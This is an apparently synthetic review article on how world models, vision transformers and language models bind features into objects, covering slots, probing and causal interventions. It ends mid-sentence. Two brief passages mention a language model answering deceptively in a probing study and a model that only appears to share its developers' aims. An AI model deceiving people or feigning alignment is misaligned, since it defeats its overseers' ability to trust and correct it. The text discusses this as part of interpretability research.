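# Emergent object representations and explicit object slots in world models

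## The binding problem and two ways to represent objects

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, often given the actions of an agent such as a robot. It needs an internal description of what the camera sees, and researchers disagree about what form that should take. Some build networks that reserve a separate vector, called a slot, for each object. Others train networks without slots and then look for representations of objects in what the network has learned. An older puzzle about neural networks, the binding problem, underlies this disagreement and appears even in very simple scenes.

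If a network describes a red cube and a blue ball by listing the features present (red, blue, cube, ball), a blue cube and a red ball would give the same list, so nothing that works from the list alone can tell which colour goes with which shape. The same thing happens if each feature is a vector and the network adds the vectors up, because red + cube + blue + ball equals blue + cube + red + ball. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a red apple and a green pear, and trace a simple form of it back to Rosenblatt in 1961.

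Binding means keeping track of which features belong to which object. A crude way to do this is to give every combination of features its own unit, such as one for "red cube" and another for "blue ball". With ten colours and ten shapes, this takes 100 units, while representing the features separately would take 20. Adding ten textures raises those numbers to 1,000 and 30. The lack of overlap between units may be an even bigger problem. A "red cube" unit has nothing in common with a "red ball" unit, so what the network learns about red cubes does not carry over to red balls, and it cannot easily detect that two objects share a colour.

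### What an object representation has to do

Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into segregation, representation and composition. A network can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

Segregation is the process of dividing raw input into objects. Colour alone would be enough to separate the cube from the ball, but in general there is no single right way to divide a scene. Someone moving a stack of chairs does best to treat the stack as one object, while someone counting the chairs needs to treat each chair as an object, and someone repairing a chair needs to treat its legs as separate objects. Because the useful objects vary with the task, Greff and colleagues think that human labels can never cover them all and that networks must learn to segregate mostly without supervision.

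Representation, in their narrower sense, begins after the network has divided its input into objects. The network has to keep information about the cube separate from information about the ball, so that the two do not interfere. It also has to describe both in a common format so that it can compare them. The separation cannot depend on what the objects look like, because different objects can look the same. In the game of cups and balls, three identical cups change places while one of them hides a ball, and a player who tracked the cups by appearance could not tell which one hid it.

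Composition means combining these separate representations into something larger, such as the judgement that the cube stands left of the ball or the prediction that one will strike the other. Greff and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of scales. If the ball outweighs the cube and a star outweighs the ball, a viewer can infer how the scales will tip for star and cube without having seen them weighed together. Composition makes binding useful to a world model, because the same rule about collisions or weights should apply to any pair of objects, including pairs that never occurred in training.

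### How a world model takes in a scene

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, define a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on an agent's actions. In their notation, oₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ the action, rₜ the reward, and sₜ an internal state that should sum up whatever matters for predicting the future. An encoder infers sₜ from the history of observations and actions. A predictor then supplies

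p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and the action. Not every world model predicts all three, and some never produce an image at all. The division of labour between encoder and predictor matters more here than the formula, because objects can go missing at either stage: an encoder may blur the cube and the ball together, or it may keep them apart and hand them to a predictor that makes no use of the distinction.

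Many current encoders are vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of small squares and turn each square into a vector called a patch token. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) split images of 518 by 518 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 37 patches along each edge and 1,369 in all. A patch from the middle of the cube's front face is a plain red square that doesn't show where the cube ends.

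Tokens exchange information through attention. The network computes query, key and value vectors from each token. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with every token's key, scales the results, turns them into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most. The weights depend on the image, so information can flow along different paths for different scenes, and Greff and colleagues describe self-attention as a kind of soft variable binding. As Li and colleagues point out, tokens in a vision transformer have no other way to interact, so any grouping of patches into objects has to come from relations between tokens.

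### The same scene in slots and in patches

A slot-based encoder would reduce the table scene to a handful of vectors. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, an unordered set of K vectors. The designers set K in advance to the largest number of objects an image can contain. With K = 4, one vector might hold everything about the cube (red, cubic, on the left), another everything about the ball, a third everything about the table, and the last nothing. The standard algorithm, Slot Attention, makes the slots compete for parts of the image. Because the slots have no inherent order, the cube could turn up in a different vector at the next frame. To reduce this risk, the system starts each frame's slots from the previous frame's.

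A dense encoding of the same scene keeps all 1,369 patch tokens. Perhaps a hundred of them cover the cube and somewhat fewer cover the ball, but no single vector represents either object as a whole. When the cube slides to the right, different tokens encode it. Greff and colleagues discuss a closely related layout, which they call spatial slots. They object that it entangles location and separation, which makes it harder to maintain an object's identity as it moves.

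A network without slots can still bind features into objects. Greff and colleagues review an older scheme that does this, the tensor product representation. Suppose the vector a describes the red cube and the vector b describes the blue ball. The scheme gives each object a second vector, its role, takes the outer product of role and description to get a matrix, and adds the two matrices. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rows of the result are a and b, so each row is a slot. If the roles are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the rows are a + b and a − b, and neither describes a single object. The first is the ambiguous sum from the start of this section, and the second doesn't correspond to anything we would name. The matrix has still lost no information, because half the sum of the rows gives back the cube and half their difference gives back the ball. Both descriptions can be recovered whenever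 the roles are linearly independent.

Slots are a special case of a more general way to keep objects apart, and they are convenient because a person can tell in advance where to look. In the general case, the objects may be intact and fully available to the rest of the network, while an observer who does not know the roles sees only mixtures. Providing slots also does not guarantee that each one will hold a separate, whole object. Greff and colleagues note that identical slots create a symmetry, which the network has to break to avoid assigning the same content to each of them. A model with four slots can also split the cube between two of them.

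### Reading information out, and showing that a model uses it

To find objects in a network without slots, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as an object's colour, from the model's internal vectors. They leave the model unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that probing alone reveals a correlation and cannot settle whether the model uses that information.

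An experiment with coloured shapes demonstrates the gap. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained image classifiers to classify just one of these features. The features were uncorrelated in the training images, so colour could not help a network classify shapes. Probes could still decode the irrelevant features from the trained networks with above-chance accuracy, though less well than before training. Even before training, when AlexNet's weights were random and it had not learned to use colour, a probe recovered colour perfectly from its final convolutional layer.

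Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same thing in language. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe of their simplest model could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained the same model on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.4%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a related test, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy on the simplest model from about 84% to about 60%. A probe's success may therefore reflect what went into a model and be weak evidence of what the model does with it. The same problem is likely to arise when probing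 a world model built on a pretrained vision encoder.

To show that a model uses a property it represents, researchers have to intervene by altering an internal vector and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes setting a property to another value from removing it. In the table scene, researchers could change "red" to "green" in whichever part of the state describes the cube, then run the predictor. If the model relies on that part for the cube's colour, the predicted frames should show a green cube on the same path as before and a ball that is still blue. If the ball also turns green, researchers have found information about colour but not what binds it to the cube.

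Removal needs more care, since damaging any part of a network may degrade its output. Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, removes a property from a representation and measures the effect on behaviour. As a control, which *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Only the difference between the effects of the two removals counts as evidence. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's score on a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

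*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows the contrast within a single language model that answers factual questions truthfully or deceptively. It splits the model's internal activity into many features, then ranks them both by how heavily a probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Deleting the features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answers far more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A probe can therefore be partly right about which features the model uses, but its accuracy doesn't show which part is right.

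### What is in dispute

Whether training alone gives a network objects it can use is a separate question from whether those objects are enough for an auditor, who has to check that the model's internal variables match things people can name and that its predictions depend on them. A network would be able to use the objects in the matrix with rows a + b and a − b, but an auditor would have considerable trouble checking it.

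In 2020, Greff and colleagues thought object representations were unlikely to emerge just from larger networks and more data. They cited evidence that apparent object detectors in vision networks were better understood as texture detectors that correlated with objects. They conceded that scale had produced promising results in large language models, but remained pessimistic about raw perceptual data. They proposed building in a small set of biases to help networks bind features into objects. They treated slots as the simplest of several mechanisms for this and said explicit symbolic structure was not required. In 2025, Li and colleagues responded directly to this pessimism. Using probes on transformers not designed for binding, they could determine from two patch tokens whether the patches belonged to the same object.

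The second question matters because testing a model's outputs may not be enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to the more sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. It also argues that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. A world model might predict well on every test scene by relying on something that fails in a new scene.

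Researchers have taken three positions. Some favour explicit slots, which give each object a separate place in the architecture. They argue that networks without slots do not reliably keep objects apart and learn representations that people cannot easily inspect. Others, including Li and colleagues, favour emergence. They argue that suitable training objectives can produce binding in ordinary transformers, perhaps with minimal changes to the architecture, and that dedicated object modules may therefore be unnecessary. A third group favours hybrids, which add slots to the features of a large pretrained model. DINOSAUR does this, according to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), and *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) does it for a world model that plans actions.

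## Object grouping in vision transformers trained without slots

The first evidence that vision transformers learn to pick out objects without slots came from their attention maps. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a model called DINO on unlabeled images. The model has a token for each image patch and a summary token that gathers information from the whole image. In the last layer, the patches that the summary token attended to most strongly matched the shapes of objects. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes how to turn this attention into a mask. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel. In each head, the dot products of the summary token's query with every patch's key form a map. Averaging these maps over the heads and applying a threshold gives the mask.

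Caron and colleagues thought this information emerged less clearly in transformers trained on labels and in convolutional networks. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared attention masks with human-drawn outlines and found that masks from three other self-supervised methods, MoCo, MAE and BEiT, could match objects about as well as DINO's. The maps are also far from binding features to individual objects. They separate a salient foreground from everything else, so a photograph of two zebras can produce one bright region covering both.

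### Why matching two views could reward grouping

DINO trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The training code cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph and alters their colours. The teacher receives only the large crops, and the student receives all ten. The student learns to produce a summary that matches the teacher's summary of a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

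Suppose one crop shows a dog's head against a hedge and the other shows its back legs on a lawn. Because the backgrounds differ, summaries of the two crops will match better if they describe the dog. It would help to know which patches show the dog, because the network could then pool the evidence from those patches and leave out the background. Li and colleagues explain their results for DINO models in a similar way, arguing that the training loss favours object-level features that persist across views. They did not retrain any models to test this explanation.

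Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, did retrain DINO with parts of the training recipe changed, though to study a different property. They tested whether the patch tokens could match the same part of an object, such as a cat's left ear, across two photographs. With two large crops of the same image, the model matched 31.2% of points correctly, and adding the small crops raised this only to 32.0%. The score fell to 20.1% when every view showed the same region and only the colours changed, and to 7.3% when the crops came from two different images of the same category.

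The displacement between crops therefore matters, as the explanation predicts. But matching views rewards recognizing the category at least as directly as it rewards distinguishing individuals. A network can match ears between cats without representing which ear belongs to which cat, and in a photograph of two dogs, a summary that amounts to "dog" would fit either crop.

### Probing pairs of patches

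Li and colleagues trained probes on pairs of patch tokens from the same image, rather than on the summary token, to predict whether both patches lie on the same object, a relation they call IsSameObject. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They tried several kinds of probe because the kind that works best is a clue to how the model encodes the relation.

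The linear probe computes σ(Wx + Wy + b) for two patches x and y, where W is a row of learned weights, b is a constant and σ squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose Wx is 3 for every patch of a red cube and 1 for every patch of a blue ball. Two cube patches then add up to 6, two ball patches to 2, and a mixed pair to 4. The mixed pair's sum is always halfway between the sums of the matching pairs, so no threshold can separate it from both.

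The quadratic probe multiplies the two vectors instead:

σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b).

W₁ and W₂ project the patches onto a few directions, and the probe takes the dot product of the projections. W₂ is the same as W₁ except that some of its rows change sign. If cube patches have the value +1 along one direction and ball patches have −1, two cube patches or two ball patches give +1, and a cube patch with a ball patch gives −1. Li and colleagues also tried a diagonal version, which multiplies each dimension of x only by the same dimension of y. It did worse than the full version, which suggests that the relation depends on combinations of dimensions rather than on a few dedicated ones.

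The pointwise probes classify each patch separately before comparing them. They turn x into a list of probabilities, p = softmax(W_c x + b), turn y into a similar list q, and score the pair by p·q, which is high when both lists give the same label a high probability. The labels are object classes, such as "car", in one version and identities within the image, such as "object 3", in the other. The quadratic probe performed better than both. Class labels cannot distinguish one car from another, and Li and colleagues argue that forcing each patch into a discrete label discards information that a direct comparison can use.

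The quadratic probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, a later member of the DINO family. Always answering "different" gives 72.6%, because most pairs of patches lie on different objects. The probe made nearly two thirds fewer errors than that baseline. A threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings reached 77.16%.

Attention scores have the same quadratic form as this probe, so a later layer could in principle use the relation to determine which patches exchange information. Li and colleagues found that attention weights in middle layers correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (r = 0.163 and r = 0.201 in the two examples they plot). They point out that attention serves many functions besides binding.

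### Differences between training methods

The four sizes of DINOv2 scored between 86.7% and 90.2%. A transformer trained on category labels scored 84.2%, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, scored 82.9%. A masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, scored 76.3%. Since all of these are vision transformers, Li and colleagues concluded that binding comes from particular training objectives rather than from the architecture.

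In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) got a very different result for MAE. They trained the same quadratic probe on synthetic images, each containing two identical coloured blobs, to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. MAE scored highest of their seven models.

| Training method | Photographs, Li and colleagues | Identical blobs, Tartaglini and Lepori |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 98.7% |
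| Category labels | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| MAE | 76.3% | 99.0% |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 72.6% | 50.1% |

The models in the first column of results are larger than those in the second, and plain blobs are far easier to separate than objects in a cluttered room. MAE's score on blobs shows that a transformer trained by masked reconstruction has some grouping information, but it doesn't show that MAE binds objects in photographs.

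Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the cue behind the grouping. They rotated or rearranged the patches within each blob, which broke up the outline but kept the contents of every patch. Each model's best accuracy fell by 6 to 12 points. They then found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when an edge continues from one patch into the next. Replacing the output of five such heads with its average usually lowered the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, though they call this result somewhat preliminary. Accuracy on the scrambled images stayed above 81%, so continuous edges explain only part of the grouping.

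### Features, binding and identical cars

To isolate the signal, Li and colleagues assume that each token is a sum of two parts,

h(x) = f(x) + b(x),

where f holds features such as texture and shape, and b marks which other tokens the patch belongs with. Researchers who study language models make a similar split and call the second part a binding ID. Now take two identical cars, A and B, and the same patch on each, such as the left headlight. The features should nearly cancel, which leaves h(Aᵢ) − h(Bᵢ) ≈ b(Aᵢ) − b(Bᵢ).

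Li and colleagues applied this to four copies of a red car, aligned so that the patch grid cut each copy in the same way. They subtracted the first car's tokens from the corresponding tokens of the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one for each car, and three directions were enough to tell them apart. Patches from all over a car therefore share an offset.

That offset may partly reflect location, because the copies are in different places and the approximation includes any effect of position in b. Li and colleagues prove that only position can distinguish identical patches. Without position codes, attention would produce exactly the same output for both headlights.

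A second image contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers, the probe's scores reflected surface appearance. In middle layers, they reflected which car a patch belonged to. Towards the top of the network, the probe increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. In a simpler image with two identical cars and a boat, scores for pairs of patches on different cars stayed near 0 before layer 12, but many were close to 1 by the final layer.

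A separate probe that predicted each patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to distinguish similar objects and later discards it to make room for category information. They base this on a few constructed images. If this pattern holds more widely, a world model that takes only the final layer's tokens as input may lose distinctions that its encoder made between identical objects in earlier layers.

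### Shuffling and injecting the binding signal

Li and colleagues also altered the binding signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the trained probe's matrix to extract a binding part from each token, b(x) = h(x)ᵀW, and shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the altered tokens and measured how much the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones. For individual objects, the overlap fell from 35.14% to 31.39% when they shuffled half of the binding parts, and to 28.19% when they shuffled all of them. For categories, it fell from 44.14% to 39.20%. The DINO training loss rose by about 9%, from 0.6182 to 0.6749.

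In the opposite experiment, they used human-drawn masks to strengthen the signal. They blended each patch's binding part with the average over its object:

b̃ᵢ = (1 − α) · (object average) + α · bᵢ.

At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 every patch of an object gets the same binding part. The score for individual objects rose from 35.14% to 36.37% at α = 0.5 and to 37.02% at α = 0. The score for categories rose slightly to 44.91% at α = 0.5, then dropped to 43.59% at α = 0.

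Shuffling hurt the separation of individual objects more than the recognition of categories, as expected if b carries identity. The injection experiment is weaker evidence because the masks give the classifier part of the answer, and the gain was still less than two points. For the shuffling experiment, Li and colleagues report no comparison with shuffling a randomly chosen part of the tokens of equal size, the kind of control used in amnesic probing, so some of the damage may come simply from disturbing the tokens. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance on downstream tasks, and that the clean split into f and b is a simplifying assumption. They tested only segmentation, so whether the signal helps with visual reasoning remains unknown.

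### How far the grouping reaches

Two random patches from one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well overall without linking the far ends of anything. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, measured how often a probe joins two patches of the same object as the distance d between them grows. The results fit the curve

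P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

The constant λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, c is the value at which it levels off, and a is the total amount it falls. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, Singal estimated λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43 on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. With a = 0.34, which roughly reproduces the reported probabilities for near and far pairs, the probability for two patches 5.5 apart is 0.34 × 0.37 + 0.43, or about 0.56. It falls to 0.48 at 11 patches and 0.45 at 16.5, and barely changes beyond that.

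This weakness is most visible on large objects. On ADE20K, the probe joined 97.5% of same-object pairs when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% when it covered 64 or more. Size seems to matter mainly because large objects contain more distant pairs. For patches three to six apart, DINOv3's probability was 0.66 or 0.67 whether the object was small or large.

Singal also found that the probe was less likely to reject a pair of patches from different objects when both objects belonged to the same class. This deficit was 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. It was still 12.6 points after matching pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching for object size. Using a threshold on the similarity of the two tokens instead of the probe gave a deficit of only 4.8 to 6.0 points, so token similarity accounts for less than half of the effect. On COCO, the probe's deficit was 10.5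 points overall and 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.

As Singal notes, the decay with distance is the less surprising of the two findings because neighbouring patches tend to have similar features. Its size also depends on the probe. In DINOv3, the probability fell by 0.19 between near and far pairs with a quadratic probe and by 0.44 with a small neural network. In DINOv2, it fell more with the quadratic probe (0.44) than with the neural network (0.36). The training pairs may also contribute to the decay, because Singal balanced them between same and different objects but not by distance. A probe could therefore learn that nearby patches usually belong together and apply this rule using the position information in the tokens. The decay is well supported across probes, datasets and models, but a figure such as 5.5 patches depends on both the model and the probe.

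The confusion within classes is harder to explain away, because it remained after the matching and appeared on both datasets. It also partly agrees with what Li and colleagues found for the red cars in their image. Their test suggests that the confusion should be worst at the top of the network, but the deficit Singal measured for DINOv2 peaked about halfway up and shrank to 4.0 points in the last layer. Exact copies may behave differently from ordinary objects of the same class, but neither study settles this.

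Singal's measurements reproduce Li and colleagues' finding of a strong IsSameObject signal in CLIP and a very weak one in MAE. But they undermine the inference from 90% accuracy to tokens that represent whole, individual objects. A probe can reach 90% while failing on many pairs of tokens at opposite ends of a bus, or on neighbouring people in a crowd. Those failures would matter to a world model that has to predict how each object moves.

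### Telling individuals apart at equal distances

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) tests whether a measure can tell if two patches belong to the same object, controlling for distance and category. It compares pairs of patches on one zebra with pairs on two different zebras in the same image, using the same displacement for both, such as three patches across and one down. Each measure's score is the chance that it ranks a same-zebra pair above a different-zebra pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the matched displacements, proximity alone would have scored 0.79 on COCO.

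Without training a probe, they compared whole tokens by their similarity, did the same for the queries, keys and values inside each attention head, and also looked at the attention weights. In DINOv3, whole tokens scored 0.605 at separating individuals, and the attention weights of the best head scored 0.810. The figures for MAE were 0.621 and 0.812, which is further evidence against dismissing it. Attention weights separated individuals least well in the original DINO, at 0.627, and in a model trained on category labels, at 0.648. In all eight models tested, queries, keys and attention weights separated individuals better than whole tokens or values did. The values, which make up the content that a head passes on, did better at separating categories.

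A transformer may distinguish two zebras mainly by where their patches gather information from, while their tokens remain much alike. This could explain how Singal found confusion between objects of the same class even though other parts of the same network separate them well. The low scores for whole tokens may understate what the tokens contain, because a trained probe can find combinations of features that plain similarity misses.

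In the heads that separate individuals best, patches on one object tend to attend to a common region. The researchers call the average position of a patch's attention its address:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼpⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that patch i gives to patch j and pⱼ is the position of patch j. In DINOv2, addresses could tell whether a head and a torso belonged to the same person with a score of 0.935. When the researchers pasted two pixel-identical zebras into a scene, each had its own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.68 patches on average and the other's by 0.98. This worked at layer 10 of 12 in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which qualifies Li and colleagues' finding that late layers lose track of identical objects. The distinction may persist in attention after a probe can no longer read it from the tokens, although the two teams used different sizes of DINOv2.

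Addresses can also help divide an image into objects. The researchers isolated the component of each query that steers attention towards a region, and clustered the patches by this component. On COCO scenes with repeated objects, the clusters scored 0.615 for agreement with the true objects, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering the final tokens in the same way scored 0.289, and SPOT, a slot model built on DINO features, scored 0.356. The score excludes the background, which the clusters broke into fragments, and their object boundaries were imperfect.

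To test whether the steering component controls attention, they took a patch on person A in each of 215 scenes and replaced the component in its query with the one from a patch on person B. The swap moved the share of attention on B minus the share on A from −0.50 to +0.22. Random changes of equal size that left the component alone, a kind of control the earlier shuffling lacked, moved it only to −0.49. The swap mostly affected the head they edited. Later heads shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A, so the swap did not reassign the patch to another person throughout the network.

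### From grouped patches to bound features

A network that groups patches correctly must still match each colour to the right shape. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the IsSameObject study with some of the same authors, measured how well models do this. It used generated images of 18 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. It defined binding information as the mutual information between a model's vectors and the full list of which colour-and-shape combinations are present in the image.

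For the test images, that list carried 39.9 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on the summary token of DINOv2-Large recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%). A probe that first selects the relevant patches from the full set of patch tokens recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%). A linear probe on the summary token did far worse, recovering only 0.3 bits beyond what one could infer from knowing which colours and shapes were in the image, while a quadratic probe recovered 12.5.

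The objects in these images did not overlap, so their locations already separate most of their features, and a probe can do much of its task by finding the right patches. Huang and colleagues caution that their probes measure information that a model may never use. They also tested scenes of simple solids in which some objects partly hid others, this time combining the summary token with an average of the patch tokens. As they lowered the camera and more of the solids overlapped, the share of binding information beyond the features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal found that occlusion had almost no effect on patch grouping after matching for object size. Both results can hold, because a network may still group the visible patches of a half-hidden cylinder while an average over the whole image no longer preserves which colour belongs to it.

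## How language and vision-language models bind objects to their properties

Li and colleagues' split of a patch token into features and a binding part has a precedent in research on text. A language model that reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand has to keep each person with the right country, much as a vision model has to keep "red" with "cube". The model can't have learned these pairings in training, because they hold only in this text, so they must be somewhere in the vectors it computes as it reads. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the pairings in those vectors.

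### Content plus an index

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model numbers the pairs and adds a vector for the number, which they call a binding ID, to the vector for the content. The four words in the example then have these vectors:

| Person | Country |
|---|---|
| f(Alice) + p₀ | f(France) + c₀ |
| f(Bob) + p₁ | f(Thailand) + c₁ |

Here f stands for content, and p and c are the indices for people and countries. To answer where Bob lives, the model takes the index in Bob's vector, finds the country with the matching index and outputs its capital, Bangkok. The two halves of an index, such as p₁ and c₁, are different vectors, so the model must have learned that they go together.

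Adding vectors made the red cube and blue ball ambiguous at the start, but it causes no ambiguity here because each sum contains only one piece of content and one index, and the sums stay at separate words.

The indices cannot be observed directly, but their differences can. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of many countries in second place and subtracted the average for countries in first place. The content cancels out, leaving c₁ − c₀. They added this difference to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's, which gives

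France: f(France) + c₁,
Thailand: f(Thailand) + c₀.

The text and the content of each vector are unchanged, but France now has the index that matches Bob's. If the account is right, the model should answer Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob.

Meta's LLaMA-30B behaved as predicted. Swapping the countries' indices lowered its accuracy, measured against the original text, from at least 99% to at most 3%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the swap reversed the pairings rather than just destroying them. Swapping the people's indices had the same effect. Swapping both, which makes the original pairs match again, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length instead left accuracy at 97% or more.

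In a related test, replacing France's whole vector with that of a country in the same position in another text made the model pair Alice with the new country, while its answer for Bob did not change. A country's vector therefore carries both its content and its index, and the model can use both in a different text.

### Moving the words and mapping the indices

Feng and Steinhardt found evidence that the model doesn't pair Bob with Thailand just because the two words are close together. They edited the transformer's encoding of word position so that Alice's and Bob's vectors gradually swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, whichever country moved later in the text became slightly more probable, regardless of whose it was. They attribute this to a general bias towards later words, since a model that relied on position for binding would have switched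 its answers completely.

They then tested which vectors can serve as indices. Removing the difference between the two pairs' indices reduced accuracy to chance. They then assigned new indices from the plane defined by the indices of the first three pairs in a list. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the new indices were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. Combinations of the three original indices worked even with negative weights, but random vectors did not. The indices seem to be points in a continuous space, and the model can confuse two of them if they are too close.

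The space extends beyond people and countries. On the capitals task with three pairs, accuracy was 88% using index differences from the same task, 80% using those from a task about fruits, 71% using those from a task about coloured shapes and 47% using those from biographies, with chance at 33%. In both the LLaMA and Pythia families, swaps were more effective in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model binds an attribute directly to an entity, without a shared index.

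### The index as a place in a list

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that the numbers assigned to the pairs, starting from zero, largely encode order. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors for the box names. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes' positions along one of these directions followed the order in which they appeared in the text.

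Pushing Box Z's vector along this direction changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and pushing it further produced the contents of later boxes. The steps did not match the boxes exactly. In one example, six equal steps gave stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, repeating the map and skipping the coat that came after it. Dai and colleagues explain that each rank occupies a range along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. This fits the continuous space that Feng and Steinhardt had mapped.

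An index of order is consistent with their finding that position does not matter, because they moved the vectors after the model had computed them, and a rank already written into a vector would move with it. Rank also differs from distance in words. Dai and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding filler such as "I will find out that", which moves every box later in the text without changing their order.

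### Long lists and competing mechanisms

Lists of two or three pairs are an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to twenty pairs and found that order alone could not explain the answers. They distinguish three things a model could use to retrieve an answer: the pair's position in the list, the word in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer.

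To separate them, they used two texts that pair the same words differently:

| Text | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Alternative | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

They ran the model on the alternative text and copied the vector at the last word of the prompt into its run on the original text. If that vector encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it encodes a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the vector has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

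In Google's Gemma-2-2B, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of twenty pairs, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs near the indicated position, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise there. The question word and the pointer were much more precise signals and usually singled out one pair.

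The pointer is needed because each word's vector can draw only on earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can contain information about Tim, but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore cannot search the names for one that carries "tea", and must first work out a pointer to "Tim". To check that the copied vector did not already contain the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the alternative text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. Copying the vector did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did, so the model had by then replaced the pointer with the answer.

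A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities for each possible answer. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the real probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely. Position remains a strong but imprecise cue in long lists, since a formula using position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84 when the signal could spread over neighbouring pairs.

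The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of them, adding about 10,000 tokens of filler between the pairs weakened retrieval based on the question word and almost erased position information for the first half of the list, except for the first pair. At least in text, then, a clean result with two objects does not reliably predict what happens with twenty.

### Position IDs in images

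A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, to a language model. The encoder turns the image into tokens, a small connecting network converts them into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the words. This raises the question of whether the language model also uses an index to bind the features of objects in the image.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They showed it several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, then had it complete the caption. At the caption's last word, the model's vector reflected the remaining object's location most clearly in layers 19 and 20, and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27. The model seemed to locate the object before retrieving its colour and shape. The researchers call the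 representation of the location a position ID.

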